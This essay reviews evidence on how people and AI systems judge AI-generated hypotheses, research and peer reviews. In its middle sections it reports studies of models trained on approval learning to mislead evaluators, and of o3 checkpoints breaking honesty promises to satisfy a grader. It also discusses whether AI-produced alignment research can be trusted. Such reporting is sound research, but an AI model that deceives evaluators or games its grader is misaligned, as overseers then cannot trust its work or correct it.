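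Gartenberg and colleagues also say that writing quality has declined, based partly on an average Flesch score that was 1.28 standard deviations lower in January 2026 than five years earlier. Kusumegi and colleagues used the same score but described low-scoring writing as complex, and found that this complexity was associated with a better chance of publication in human-written papers. Longer words and sentences lower the score, but whether they make the writing bad depends on what they are used for, which the formula doesn't measure.

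*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) gives a more favourable picture. Among 69,209 health informatics articles, those that a classifier labelled as AI-assisted had about the same visibility and impact as the others. However, all of these articles had already been published. Journals could have rejected most of the weak AI-assisted papers, or held AI-assisted papers to a higher standard, and that might explain the similarity.

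Experiments can separate readers' attitudes to AI from the quality of the text by changing only who readers believe wrote it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 such experiments with 27,491 participants, who consistently rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI had written it or helped. Readers may value a human author more in a story than in a methods section, so the penalty for research could be smaller.

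Disclosing AI assistance may hurt research manuscripts too. In a controlled experiment described in Li's *AI Disclosure Without Protection* (2026), disclosure lowered the manuscripts' average quality rating and made the ratings more varied. Both effects were strongest when authors had used AI to generate content, not just for minor editing. AI reviewers may instead favor AI-assisted writing, since *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that they scored human-written papers higher after a language model had polished the prose.

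These experiments test the effect of a label, but reviewers seldom see one. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI use* (2026) describes a study of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023. Only 76 of them disclosed using AI writing tools, although 70% of the journals had rules on this. Among papers suspected of using the tools, about one in 40 disclosed it.

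Authors have little reason to be more open about using AI. Li reviewed the policies of ten publishers, conferences and other bodies and found that nine required disclosure, while the tenth banned AI-generated text. Only Wiley stated that using AI in preparing a manuscript is not grounds for rejection, and it did so in its guidelines for authors, not reviewers. A reviewer who marks papers down for disclosed AI use will therefore penalise only the one in 40 AI-using authors who admitted it.

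## Can experts judge AI-generated ideas that nobody has tested?

Unlike most manuscripts, a new hypothesis comes without results, so someone choosing between AI-generated hypotheses can only judge how original, workable and plausible each one seems. The largest study of such judgements is *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

### What 6,749 scientists thought of AI hypotheses

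Bao and colleagues started from 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. An AI model extracted each preprint's question, background and hypotheses. Twenty-six models then proposed hypotheses from the question and background alone. Authors received five clearly different AI hypotheses about their paper's question and rated each for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their willingness to adopt it. The study collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists.

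That is about one scientist for every 18 preprints. The scientists who replied were similar to those who didn't in field and other recorded characteristics, though people curious about AI may have been more likely to take part.

The scientists cared more about whether an idea was likely to be true than about whether it was new. On a nine-point scale, an extra point for probability went with 0.31 more points of willingness to adopt the idea, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. The grant reviewers discussed earlier, who also had no results to look at, were similarly cautious.

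The scientists also preferred AI ideas that resembled their own hypotheses. Bao and colleagues measured this resemblance with software that scores how close two texts are in meaning, up to 1 for identical texts. An idea that scored 0.1 higher received about 0.34 more points for probability and 0.23 more for feasibility, but 0.32 fewer for novelty. Scientists were also 0.13 points more willing to adopt it than those ratings would predict.

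Some of this preference may be reasonable, because the scientists had already written a paper on the question and often had evidence for their own answer. A similar AI idea may therefore have been more likely to be true. The extra 0.13 points are harder to justify, because they remain after adjusting for how probable, feasible and novel the scientist thought the idea was.

Highly cited scientists were less willing to adopt AI ideas, although they rated the quality of the ideas no lower than other scientists did. Social scientists gave the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability. All 26 models were less likely than the scientists to propose that something has no effect, so a reader choosing among AI hypotheses will rarely see one that does.

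Nobody tested the hypotheses afterwards, so we don't know how often the scientists were right. A high rating for probability means only that a scientist found the idea believable. This matters most for an idea unlike anything the scientist had considered, which would tend to get a low rating whether or not it was true.

### Can AI predict the ratings?

Bao and colleagues asked three AI models to rate the same ideas using the same instructions. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any measure. The models scored nearly everything a little above the middle of the scale, even when told to use the extremes. All three date from 2025, so newer models may do better.

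A correlation of 0.35 is weak, but human experts might not do much better. Bornmann and colleagues found that agreement between journal reviewers averaged 0.34, on a slightly different statistic.

The team then trained a smaller model on the scientists' ratings and tested whether it could pick which of two ideas a scientist had rated higher. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Share of pairs ranked as the scientist ranked them | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
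|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained model, social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, without this training | 43% | 41% | 55% |

The untrained model fell below 50% on two measures, probably because it often gave both ideas nearly the same score.

Bao and colleagues compare these results with how often two human reviewers at the same conference ranked a pair of papers in the same order, which was 61%. But those reviewers were judging finished papers, mostly written by humans, while the trained model was judging untested AI-generated hypotheses, so the comparison doesn't show that the model judges ideas better than a second scientist would.

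Predicting which idea an expert will prefer is also different from predicting which idea is better. Suppose scientists pick the better of two ideas 60% of the time, and a model correctly predicts their choice 69% of the time. If the model predicts their right and wrong choices equally well, its prediction will be the better idea only about 54% of the time (0.69 × 0.6 + 0.31 × 0.4).

### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

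A pair of studies on language model research followed ideas through to a test. In the earlier one, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 researchers each wrote one idea. An AI system generated 4,000 ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates, and ranked the 200 or so that remained. Then 79 experts wrote 298 reviews without knowing which ideas came from AI. On a ten-point scale, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. Overall scores were about the same, at 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ones.

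In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one idea to carry out, from a set of 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones. The researchers could change experimental details but not the main method. They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 experts wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

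| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also finished with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. The study is therefore good evidence that experts had overrated the AI ideas, but much weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

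Reviewers of the untested ideas often assumed that the experiments would work. One wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict", but a successful and thorough study would deserve acceptance at any conference. Reviewers of the finished projects could see disappointing results, missing comparisons and high computing requirements.

Some AI ideas had also promised more than anyone was likely to deliver. One proposed asking native speakers of several languages to judge a model's answers, which a reviewer had called a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used automatic scoring instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human judges. Researchers dropped a planned human evaluation from six AI ideas but from none of the human ideas. Even without those six, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

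The way the AI system chose its ideas may have contributed too. Si and colleagues picked the ranking model because it was fairly good at telling accepted conference papers from rejected ones. Choosing the most acceptable-looking of about 200 ideas favours those that look better than they are. The human writers submitted only one idea each, so their ideas were not selected this way.

Scores from before and after the ideas were carried out were only weakly related in most cases. The AI ideas that reviewers had found most exciting tended to do worse, but 24 ideas are too few to support a firm conclusion. All of the ideas were about ways of prompting language models, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model, so results may differ for other fields and newer systems.

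The scores for finished projects are still opinions, even if better informed. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used an objective outcome instead. They described two methods from a published paper and asked which had done better on a set of standard tests. Five specialists judged each of 45 pairs, and their majority vote was right on 22 (48.9%). A language model the team had trained on the results of 6,000 earlier comparisons got 29 right (64.4%).

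The specialists judged only 45 pairs, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 64%. The model's advantage is more convincing on the full set of 1,585 pairs, where it was right 77% of the time, though no specialists judged that set. The model was also right 63.6% of the time on unpublished projects from the follow-up by Si and colleagues.

Its accuracy is close to that of Bao and colleagues' model, but the two figures measure different things because their model learned which ideas scientists like, while this one learned which methods had worked. Only training on results can correct a mistake that most experts share, and it requires a field that produces many results quickly.

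### How training on approval can teach a model to look right

AI developers often train language models using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers then train the first model to give answers the second rates highly. This improves the answers if people can tell good ones from bad, but otherwise it rewards a convincing wrong answer as much as a right one.

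Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 50 are right, and evaluators approve 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. They approve 65 answers, 20 of them wrong. Now suppose training makes the wrong answers more persuasive, so that evaluators approve 70% of them. They then approve 80 answers, 35 of them wrong. The approval rate has risen by 15 points, but the number of right answers hasn't changed. Approval is also weaker evidence that an answer is right, because its likelihood ratio has fallen from 2.25 to about 1.3.

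Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported an early experiment with this pattern. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task, but barely improved correctness. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the story task, and by 18.3 points for programs.

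Chandna, Fluri and Carroll showed in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the experiment had serious problems. The code had cut the stories so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The automatic grader used in training did not receive the stories. Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and reran one version of the story task with a newer model. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators, and they accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead.

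In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the original team argued that the grader's ignorance was realistic because people with little time can't check long documents either. That is a weak defence of the experiment as evidence about ordinary training, where developers would normally give the model the full text. But the set-up resembles unverifiable research, where the model and its judge may both be unable to find the right answer. The model can then improve its score only by becoming more persuasive.

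Training can also make a model more responsive to whatever its grader rewards. (A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs.) This is hard to detect, because a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows its developers whenever the two reward the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them as follows:

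1. They took two copies of the same model.
2. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewarded finishing the task, while the company's leaders preferred honesty.
3. They trained the other copy on documents stating the reverse.
4. They gave both copies a task in which the model had to break a promise of honesty to finish the work, and compared how often each broke it.

They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training. One copy of each version was taught that the grader rewarded finishing, and another was taught that it rewarded honesty. With the early version, the first copy broke its promise 40% of the time and the second did so 24% of the time. With a later version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

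These versions had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that the public used. The experiment also tested promises and coding, not the quality of research. Still, it is a reason to be careful about training an AI system to generate ideas that score well with a model like Bao and colleagues'. Scientists tend to prefer ideas close to their own, so the system could learn to offer them those.

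### Can people judge AI-produced alignment research?

The problem is especially serious in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. AI companies increasingly expect to hand this work to AI because they fear that human researchers alone will be "left in the dust", as Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research puts it in Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*. Someone will then have to decide which results to rely on.

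*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that how well people can judge AI-generated research depends on the kind of work. Carlsmith thinks people are fairly good at judging work that aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on a test, and work that resembles ordinary science, where researchers form a hypothesis and run experiments. He is much less confident about what he calls conceptual research, such as deciding whether a safety plan would work on a system that doesn't exist yet. No experiment or proof can settle such a question in time, so researchers can only think and argue about it. The slow progress of philosophy suggests that this works poorly.

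Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, make the most detailed case for worry. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute and assume that the AI systems are not trying to sabotage anything. Even so, they expect AI-produced research to contain errors that reviewers miss, for several reasons:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't.
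- AI systems make unfamiliar mistakes. For example, one might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that it was being tested.
- AI systems can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.
- Future arguments may rely on concepts that people cannot follow.

They also worry about how people will combine the results, because AI systems with the same training may make the same mistakes. Suppose ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if a new system is safe as if it is dangerous. From even odds, ten independent results would reduce the chance of danger to about 1 in 1,000. But suppose that all ten papers rely on the same assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false, and that if it is false, a dangerous system would produce the same results as a safe one. The chance of danger is then about 1 in 6. More papers based on the same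 assumption would hardly reduce it, even if they all reported their results accurately.

One reply is that criticism is easier than invention. Complexity theorists found the flaws in Deolalikar's claimed proof that P ≠ NP within days, though none of them could prove the result themselves. Carlsmith adds that anyone who thinks human researchers could solve alignment on their own must also think they could recognise a solution. But he points out that this applies to work by human colleagues, whom reviewers can usually trust to seek the right answer. Reviewers have less reason to assume that about an AI system trained on approval.

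Criticism also helps only if someone finds the flaw. Reviewers of medical papers caught about 30% of planted major errors, and errors from an AI whose training rewarded getting past reviewers could be harder to catch. The reply is therefore strongest for errors that are easy to demonstrate once found, and weak for plausible but mistaken interpretations of experiments.

Another reply is that much alignment research gets feedback from experiments. In August 2026, Anthropic described AI agents that look for ways to reduce deception and other failures in language models. Anthropic argues that this largely avoids Bowkis and colleagues' worry, because public benchmarks measure the agents' success instead of fallible human judges. Carlsmith would use such work to make progress on the harder questions, by having AI systems run many experiments on methods for checking AI research.

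Benchmarks give reviewers firmer evidence than opinion, but a benchmark for deception covers only the situations its designers thought of. Højmark and colleagues add that a model that follows its grader may score well on safety tests and behave differently when nobody is grading it. Someone still has to judge how well a good score predicts behaviour elsewhere, and Bowkis and colleagues think people get that kind of judgement wrong.

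Formal proofs leave a similar gap, because a proof assistant can't check whether a formal statement means what was intended. Coq, for example, could not detect that the "P_not_equal_NP" theorem was empty. Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that the main bottleneck is turning a vague concern into a precise question, and that AI cannot yet replace human judgement about whether that question captures the original concern.

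Part of the disagreement is about what happens after a mistake. Physicists believed for decades that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science usually corrects itself this way, but fear that a company could release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. A commenter on the LessWrong version of Carlsmith's essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, contrasts this with research on making AI more capable, where researchers can usually try again after a failure.

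Carlsmith, like Bowkis and colleagues, proposes experiments that could narrow the dispute. Researchers could take a recent result in string theory that an AI system has never seen, and test whether physicists from other fields can reach it with the system's help. They could also hide errors in a set of papers and count how many of the errors reviewers find. These experiments would measure how well people judge work beyond their own expertise, as long as some expert already knows the answer. They can't directly measure how often people miss an error that no expert would recognise.

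## How do AI reviewers judge research, and where do they fail?

Conferences that struggle to find enough human reviewers have begun to use AI reviewers as well. An AI reviewer is a language model that receives a paper and instructions, usually with a rubric (a list of criteria), and returns criticisms, scores or both. Simple ones read the paper once with a single prompt, while more elaborate ones read it several times, checking a different criterion each time, and then combine the results.

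An AI reviewer can be good at one part of the job and bad at another. It might find a wrong equation but give scores that correlate poorly with human scores. It might also match those scores and still fail to recognise an important paper, as human reviewers often do.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

AAAI is a large AI conference, and its 2026 edition gave every paper that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe the system, which used OpenAI's GPT-5. It reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 each, in four steps:

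1. Software converted each PDF to text, because the model misread some equations and tables in the PDF alone.
2. The model examined the paper's story (whether the evidence supports the claimed contribution), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate passes. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work.
3. It combined its findings into a draft review.
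4. It compared the draft with the paper, looked for unsupported claims, and revised it.

The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. The model was instructed to ignore preprints when searching for related work. This keeps out unreliable references but could also exclude relevant work that had not yet passed peer review.

Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about one review, in which they rated their agreement with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors and 0.48 higher for thoroughness. But they scored 0.38 points worse for overemphasising minor issues and 0.22 worse for making technical errors of their own. About half of the committee members who responded said the AI review had missed something a human would probably have caught, and only 14% said it had changed their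 view of the paper.

People chose whether to respond, and they knew which reviews came from AI. Authors liked the AI reviews more than committee members did, perhaps partly because the AI reviews never recommended rejection.

### Finding errors

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on planted errors. They had GPT-5.4 make 783 damaging changes to 120 papers from the previous year's conference, one change per copy. A model then judged whether each review identified the problem.

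| Where the error was | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

Separate passes clearly help, but the system lost some errors when it merged its findings. The pass devoted to significance found 53% of the significance errors, and only 45% reached the final review. The test also doesn't count false alarms, so it wouldn't penalize a reviewer that found every planted error by objecting to everything.

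The 64% isn't directly comparable with the 30% that human reviewers managed in the BMJ experiment, because the two tests used different errors in different fields. An error planted by one language model may also be unusually easy for another to find.

Weaker models do much worse. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on 145 planted errors. The models found 12% of the errors, or 22% when told to cross-check numbers and figures. Half of the reviews based on text alone described figures the model had not received.

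When a paper's errors were not planted, someone has to judge whether each criticism is right. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' referees and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

The scientists judged 92% of the criticisms by each paper's best human referee to be correct, compared with 82–86% for the AI models and 79% for the worst referee. But the AI models' correct criticisms were more often important. 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, important and well supported, compared with 48% of the best referee's. The other two models did not differ significantly from the best referee on this measure.

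The comparison probably favors the AI models somewhat. They could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged nearly nine, and a reviewer limited to five will tend to leave out the trivial ones. Even so, about a quarter of the AI criticisms were points that no human had raised, and the scientists judged 82% of those to be correct.

### Looking for counterexamples to theorems

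Mathematics allows a stricter test, because one counterexample proves that a theorem is false as stated. MathArena, a project that tests AI on mathematics, had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from arXiv papers and search for counterexamples. MathArena then verified each one and classified it by severity. Tim Gehrunger, who co-authored the study, reports the results in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

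| Result of the search | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Major error: a central claim needs reworking | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Literal gap, though the intended meaning is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |

The earlier group had 39 papers with major errors, and the later group had 2. At the earlier rate, we would expect about 8 in the later group, and we would see 2 or fewer only about 1% of the time. Minor errors also fell by nearly half, so the improvement is probably not just luck.

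Gehrunger thinks a likely explanation is that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. Many colleagues had told him they now do this before posting a paper. He also suggests that recent papers are partly AI-generated, and that a model may be worse at finding errors in AI-generated arguments. The figures therefore can't be used to determine whether the papers have improved or contain as many errors as before, with the model finding fewer of them.

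The search also cannot detect a faulty proof of a true theorem, because a true theorem has no counterexample. The share of papers with serious mistakes could therefore be higher than 6%.

### Agreeing with human scores

The most recent evidence on scores comes from *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026), which tested twenty models released between February and November 2026. The models reviewed ICLR 2027 submissions before the conference had made its decisions, so they could not have learned the outcomes.

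Guo asked each model for a rating from 1 to 4 and then for the paper's percentile among all submissions. To measure how well a model agreed with people, he averaged the scores of two of a paper's three human reviewers, then compared that average with the model's score and with the third reviewer's.

| Model | Papers | Model's correlation with the two reviewers | Third reviewer's correlation with them |
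|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 119 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 119 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

The models may therefore predict human opinion better than another human does, though the margins of error barely include the possibility of no difference. The result reflects the low agreement among human reviewers as much as the models' ability.

The models' ratings were much less useful than their percentiles. Across all twenty models, 473 of 475 ratings were a 2 or a 3, while human reviewers used the extremes of the scale in 12 of 72 reviews. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 23 of 24 papers a 2. On 40 papers from the previous year, its ratings were no better than chance at separating accepted papers from rejected ones, but its percentiles ranked the accepted paper above the rejected one in about 66% of possible pairs.

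A new version of a model can also change the recommendation for most papers. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, recommended accepting 82% of the papers (a rating of 3 or 4). Opus 5.5, released in September, recommended accepting 12%, and human reviewers 31%. Telling both versions that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions did not close the gap. Yet their percentiles for another 57 papers correlated at 0.73, so the two versions ranked papers in a similar order but had very different thresholds for acceptance. A conference that chose a cut-off score using one version would have to choose it again for the next.

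Older models tended to score too high. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found average scores of 7.3 from GPT models and 6.1 from Claude, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers of ICLR 2026. The AI scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Alharbi's two models gave rejected papers about the same score as accepted ones, between 7 and 8 out of 10.

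Baumann and colleagues also found that human scores predicted ICLR's decisions better than the scores in reviews that a detector had labelled as AI-generated. That comparison is less convincing because most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of several reviews is more reliable than a single one. The area chairs who made the decisions had also read the human reviews and may have trusted them more.

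### Recognising important work

AI reviewers seem weakest at judging importance. In the AAAI survey, the most common complaint about the AI reviews was poor judgement of novelty, significance and impact.

In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review the same 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. A third had been rejected, a third accepted as posters, and a third selected for talks, the conference's higher honour. All three models gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones, but none gave the talks significantly higher scores than the posters. Human reviewers did, with median scores of 6.5 for talks and 5.3 for posters.

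Both findings need some discounting. Alharbi points out that the public copy of an accepted ICLR paper is the final version, revised after review, while the public copy of a rejected paper is the one reviewers saw. The revisions may therefore have raised the models' scores for accepted papers. ICLR chose the talks partly on the human scores, so those scores were bound to differ. When NeurIPS had two committees choose talks independently, they agreed barely more than chance would predict, so failing to reproduce one committee's choices is weak evidence of poor judgement.

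Guo also tested models on papers that had won awards at major conferences, excluding any that a model recognised. GPT-6.1 Sol rated 16 of 20 award papers a 1 or 2, which amounts to recommending rejection, and gave them the same median percentile as ordinary submissions. Gemini 4 Argon did better, giving award papers a median percentile of 77 and ordinary submissions 58. An award is also a committee's opinion, but committees choose only a handful of papers from thousands, and it is worrying that some of the strongest current models rate them no higher than ordinary submissions.

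Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *APRES*, used citations instead. Their system searches for the rubric whose scores best predict how many influential citations a paper will receive. With OpenAI's o3, its predictions were off by 1.92 citations on average, while predictions from human reviewers' scores were off by nearly 5.

However, the papers averaged only 2.07 such citations. If the test papers were typical, predicting zero for every paper would have been off by 2.07 on average, which is almost as accurate as the AI system and far more accurate than the method based on human scores. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether AI can spot the few papers that become influential.

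### Consistent but not necessarily right

Zhao and colleagues also imitated the NeurIPS experiments to see whether AI committees are more consistent than human ones. They had o1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each compare papers in pairs, turned the results into a ranking with a chess-style rating system, and counted the top quarter as accepted.

The human committees disagreed on 23–26% of papers. Two runs of the same model disagreed on fewer, as did models from the same company. Models from different companies agreed less, and some of those pairs agreed less than two committees choosing at random would have.

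Zhao and colleagues conclude that the system gives a more reliable signal of quality than human review. The system's ratings did broadly follow conference decisions. But when two models each repeat their own choices but disagree with each other, they can't both be accurate. Suppose 25 of 100 papers deserve acceptance, and two AI committees each accept 25, with only 6 in common. If one committee has found 20 of the deserving papers, the other can have found at most 11, made up of the 6 that both accepted and the 5 that the first missed. The second committee would still look perfectly consistent if it produced the same list every time.

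### Prestige, prose and length

Human reviewers favour famous names, and at least some AI reviewers do too. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 402,500 responses from GPT-4o-mini to ten published papers, which they presented under invented author names and various universities. The model gave the same paper lower quality scores when the listed author was at a little-known public university instead of Harvard or Stanford. The effect on recommendations to reject was smaller and mostly uncertain. Howell and colleagues cite an audit of nine models that also found a preference for highly ranked institutions.

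Alharbi found no such preference in Qwen2.5-VL or Pixtral-Large, though the little-known institutions in that test were invented. All three named models are old by late-2026 standards, so current models could be either more or less biased.

Removing the names should prevent most of this bias, but a model may still identify who wrote the paper. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of Howell and colleagues' ten papers, until the team altered the titles and abstracts. Guo gave Claude Opus 5.5 the titles of 60 papers from ICLR 2026, and it correctly named the first author of 27 and gave no wrong names. A model is most likely to recognise authors whose work circulated widely before review, and an unknown author's work usually hasn't.

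AI reviewers also respond to style. Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 rewrite 60 papers without new experiments. Scores from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10. The changes were mostly stylistic, and some of the more substantive ones added interpretations that the results didn't support.

People can prefer AI-revised prose too, though. Zhao and colleagues showed machine learning researchers 364 papers, each alongside a version that AI had revised for clarity, without saying which was which. Three researchers judged each pair, and in 287 cases most of them preferred the revised version. Some of the rise in AI reviewers' scores may therefore reflect clearer writing. This is a problem when a paper gets credit for better science because it is better written.

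None of these audits tested whether AI reviewers prefer longer papers. Extra length might even hurt a paper. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) cites a finding that AI reviewers draw more than half of their criticisms from the appendix.

Fabricated papers have also won high scores from AI reviewers.

### How many reviews does AI write?

Many reviewers already use AI on their own initiative. Gusev ran two AI-text detectors on reviews from conferences and journals, setting each to flag only about one in 1,000 reviews written before 2023.

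| Reviews flagged as AI-written or AI-edited | MELD detector | GigaCheck detector |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 17.8% | 15.9% |
| ICLR 2026 | 44.6% | 16.5% |
| ICLR 2027 | 62.7% | 16.8% |
| ICML 2026 (accepted papers) | 51.5% | 30.2% |
| PLOS journals, 2024–2026 | 31.4% | 22.9% |

The detectors' results differ so much partly because they classify AI-edited reviews differently. In a test on human reviews polished by a model, MELD flagged 39.5% and GigaCheck 7.7%. GigaCheck also missed about a third of the reviews that five models had written from scratch. Another detector, used by Baumann and colleagues, classified 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated. Reviewers have clearly used AI in a large share of recent reviews, but nobody knows how many let it judge the paper for them.

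AI use may have had little effect on decisions so far. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), as summarised by Gusev, reports a randomised trial at another machine learning conference, ICML 2026. Some reviewers could make limited use of AI and others were banned from using it. Allowing AI made reviews 5.5–7% longer and left scores and decisions almost unchanged. However, 22.5% of surveyed reviewers under the ban said they had used AI anyway, which would hide part of any difference.

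### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Having several reviewers helps because each notices something different. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviews of the same paper resembled each other more than human reviews did, and that the models reused stock questions. The phrase "How does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of papers, while no comparable phrase appeared in even 1% of human reviews.

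Kim and colleagues compared the content of the criticisms, not just their wording. When they paired each criticism from one AI reviewer with each criticism from another, 21% of the pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with 3% for two human referees. The limit of five criticisms probably explains some of the gap, because shorter lists leave room for only the most obvious points. An AI reviewer and a human overlapped only slightly more than two humans did, so replacing one of three referees with AI would reduce the variety of criticisms only slightly, but replacing all three would reduce it a lot.

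Gusev found that this loss of variety may already have begun. The share of problems that two reviewers of the same ICLR paper both raised rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027, and it was higher when MELD had flagged both reviews. But ICLR also changed its form in 2027 to ask for "critical weaknesses", which could have steered all reviewers towards the same points, and overlap rose even between unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%.

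Baumann and colleagues argue that human errors partly cancel out because different people make different ones, while AI models trained on similar data tend to make the same ones. That is a good reason not to rely on AI alone, but it doesn't mean that people would catch more errors. Human reviewers found 30% of serious errors in the BMJ experiment, and an AI reviewer found 64% in the AAAI test.

| Reviewers | Errors that all of them miss |
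|---|---|
| Three people with independent blind spots | 34% |
| Three AI reviewers with identical blind spots | 36% |
| Three AI reviewers with independent blind spots | 5% |
| Three people and one AI reviewer, all independent | 12% |

The two rates come from different tests, so the table is only an illustration. On these figures, three identical AI reviewers are no better than one, and about as good as three people. Adding one AI reviewer to the three people catches nearly two-thirds of the errors they would have missed.

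The calculation assumes that an AI reviewer is as good at finding errors in AI-written papers as in human ones. If the model that wrote the paper and the model that reviews it share a blind spot, the reviewer will miss the same mistakes the author made. Gehrunger's second explanation for the drop in mathematical errors is a possible example, but none of these studies has measured the size of the effect. The 30% understates the value of a human reviewer for such a paper, because a person's mistakes are less likely to match the author's.

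Shared judgement also affects authors whom the reviewers underrate. Human committees differ enough that an author with an unusual idea has some reason to resubmit after a rejection. If every conference used the same AI reviewer to make decisions, the author would probably get the same answer everywhere until its developer released a new version.

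## How do archives, conferences and mathematicians sort AI-written papers?

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The first doubling took eight years, which is growth of about 10% a year. The second took two years, or about 40% a year. The September 2026 submissions also led to almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators, more than one for every five papers.

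Submissions grew much faster in some fields than in others. Those to arXiv's AI category rose more than sixfold in two years. Craven, a mathematician at the University of Birmingham, reports in *Where will all the papers go?* (2026) that monthly papers in mathematics rose from 4,040 in January 2026 to 6,307 in August. He says he can now press a button and get a respectable 20-page paper on a minor problem. He thinks he could produce two a day and still read them closely enough that any remaining errors would be subtle.

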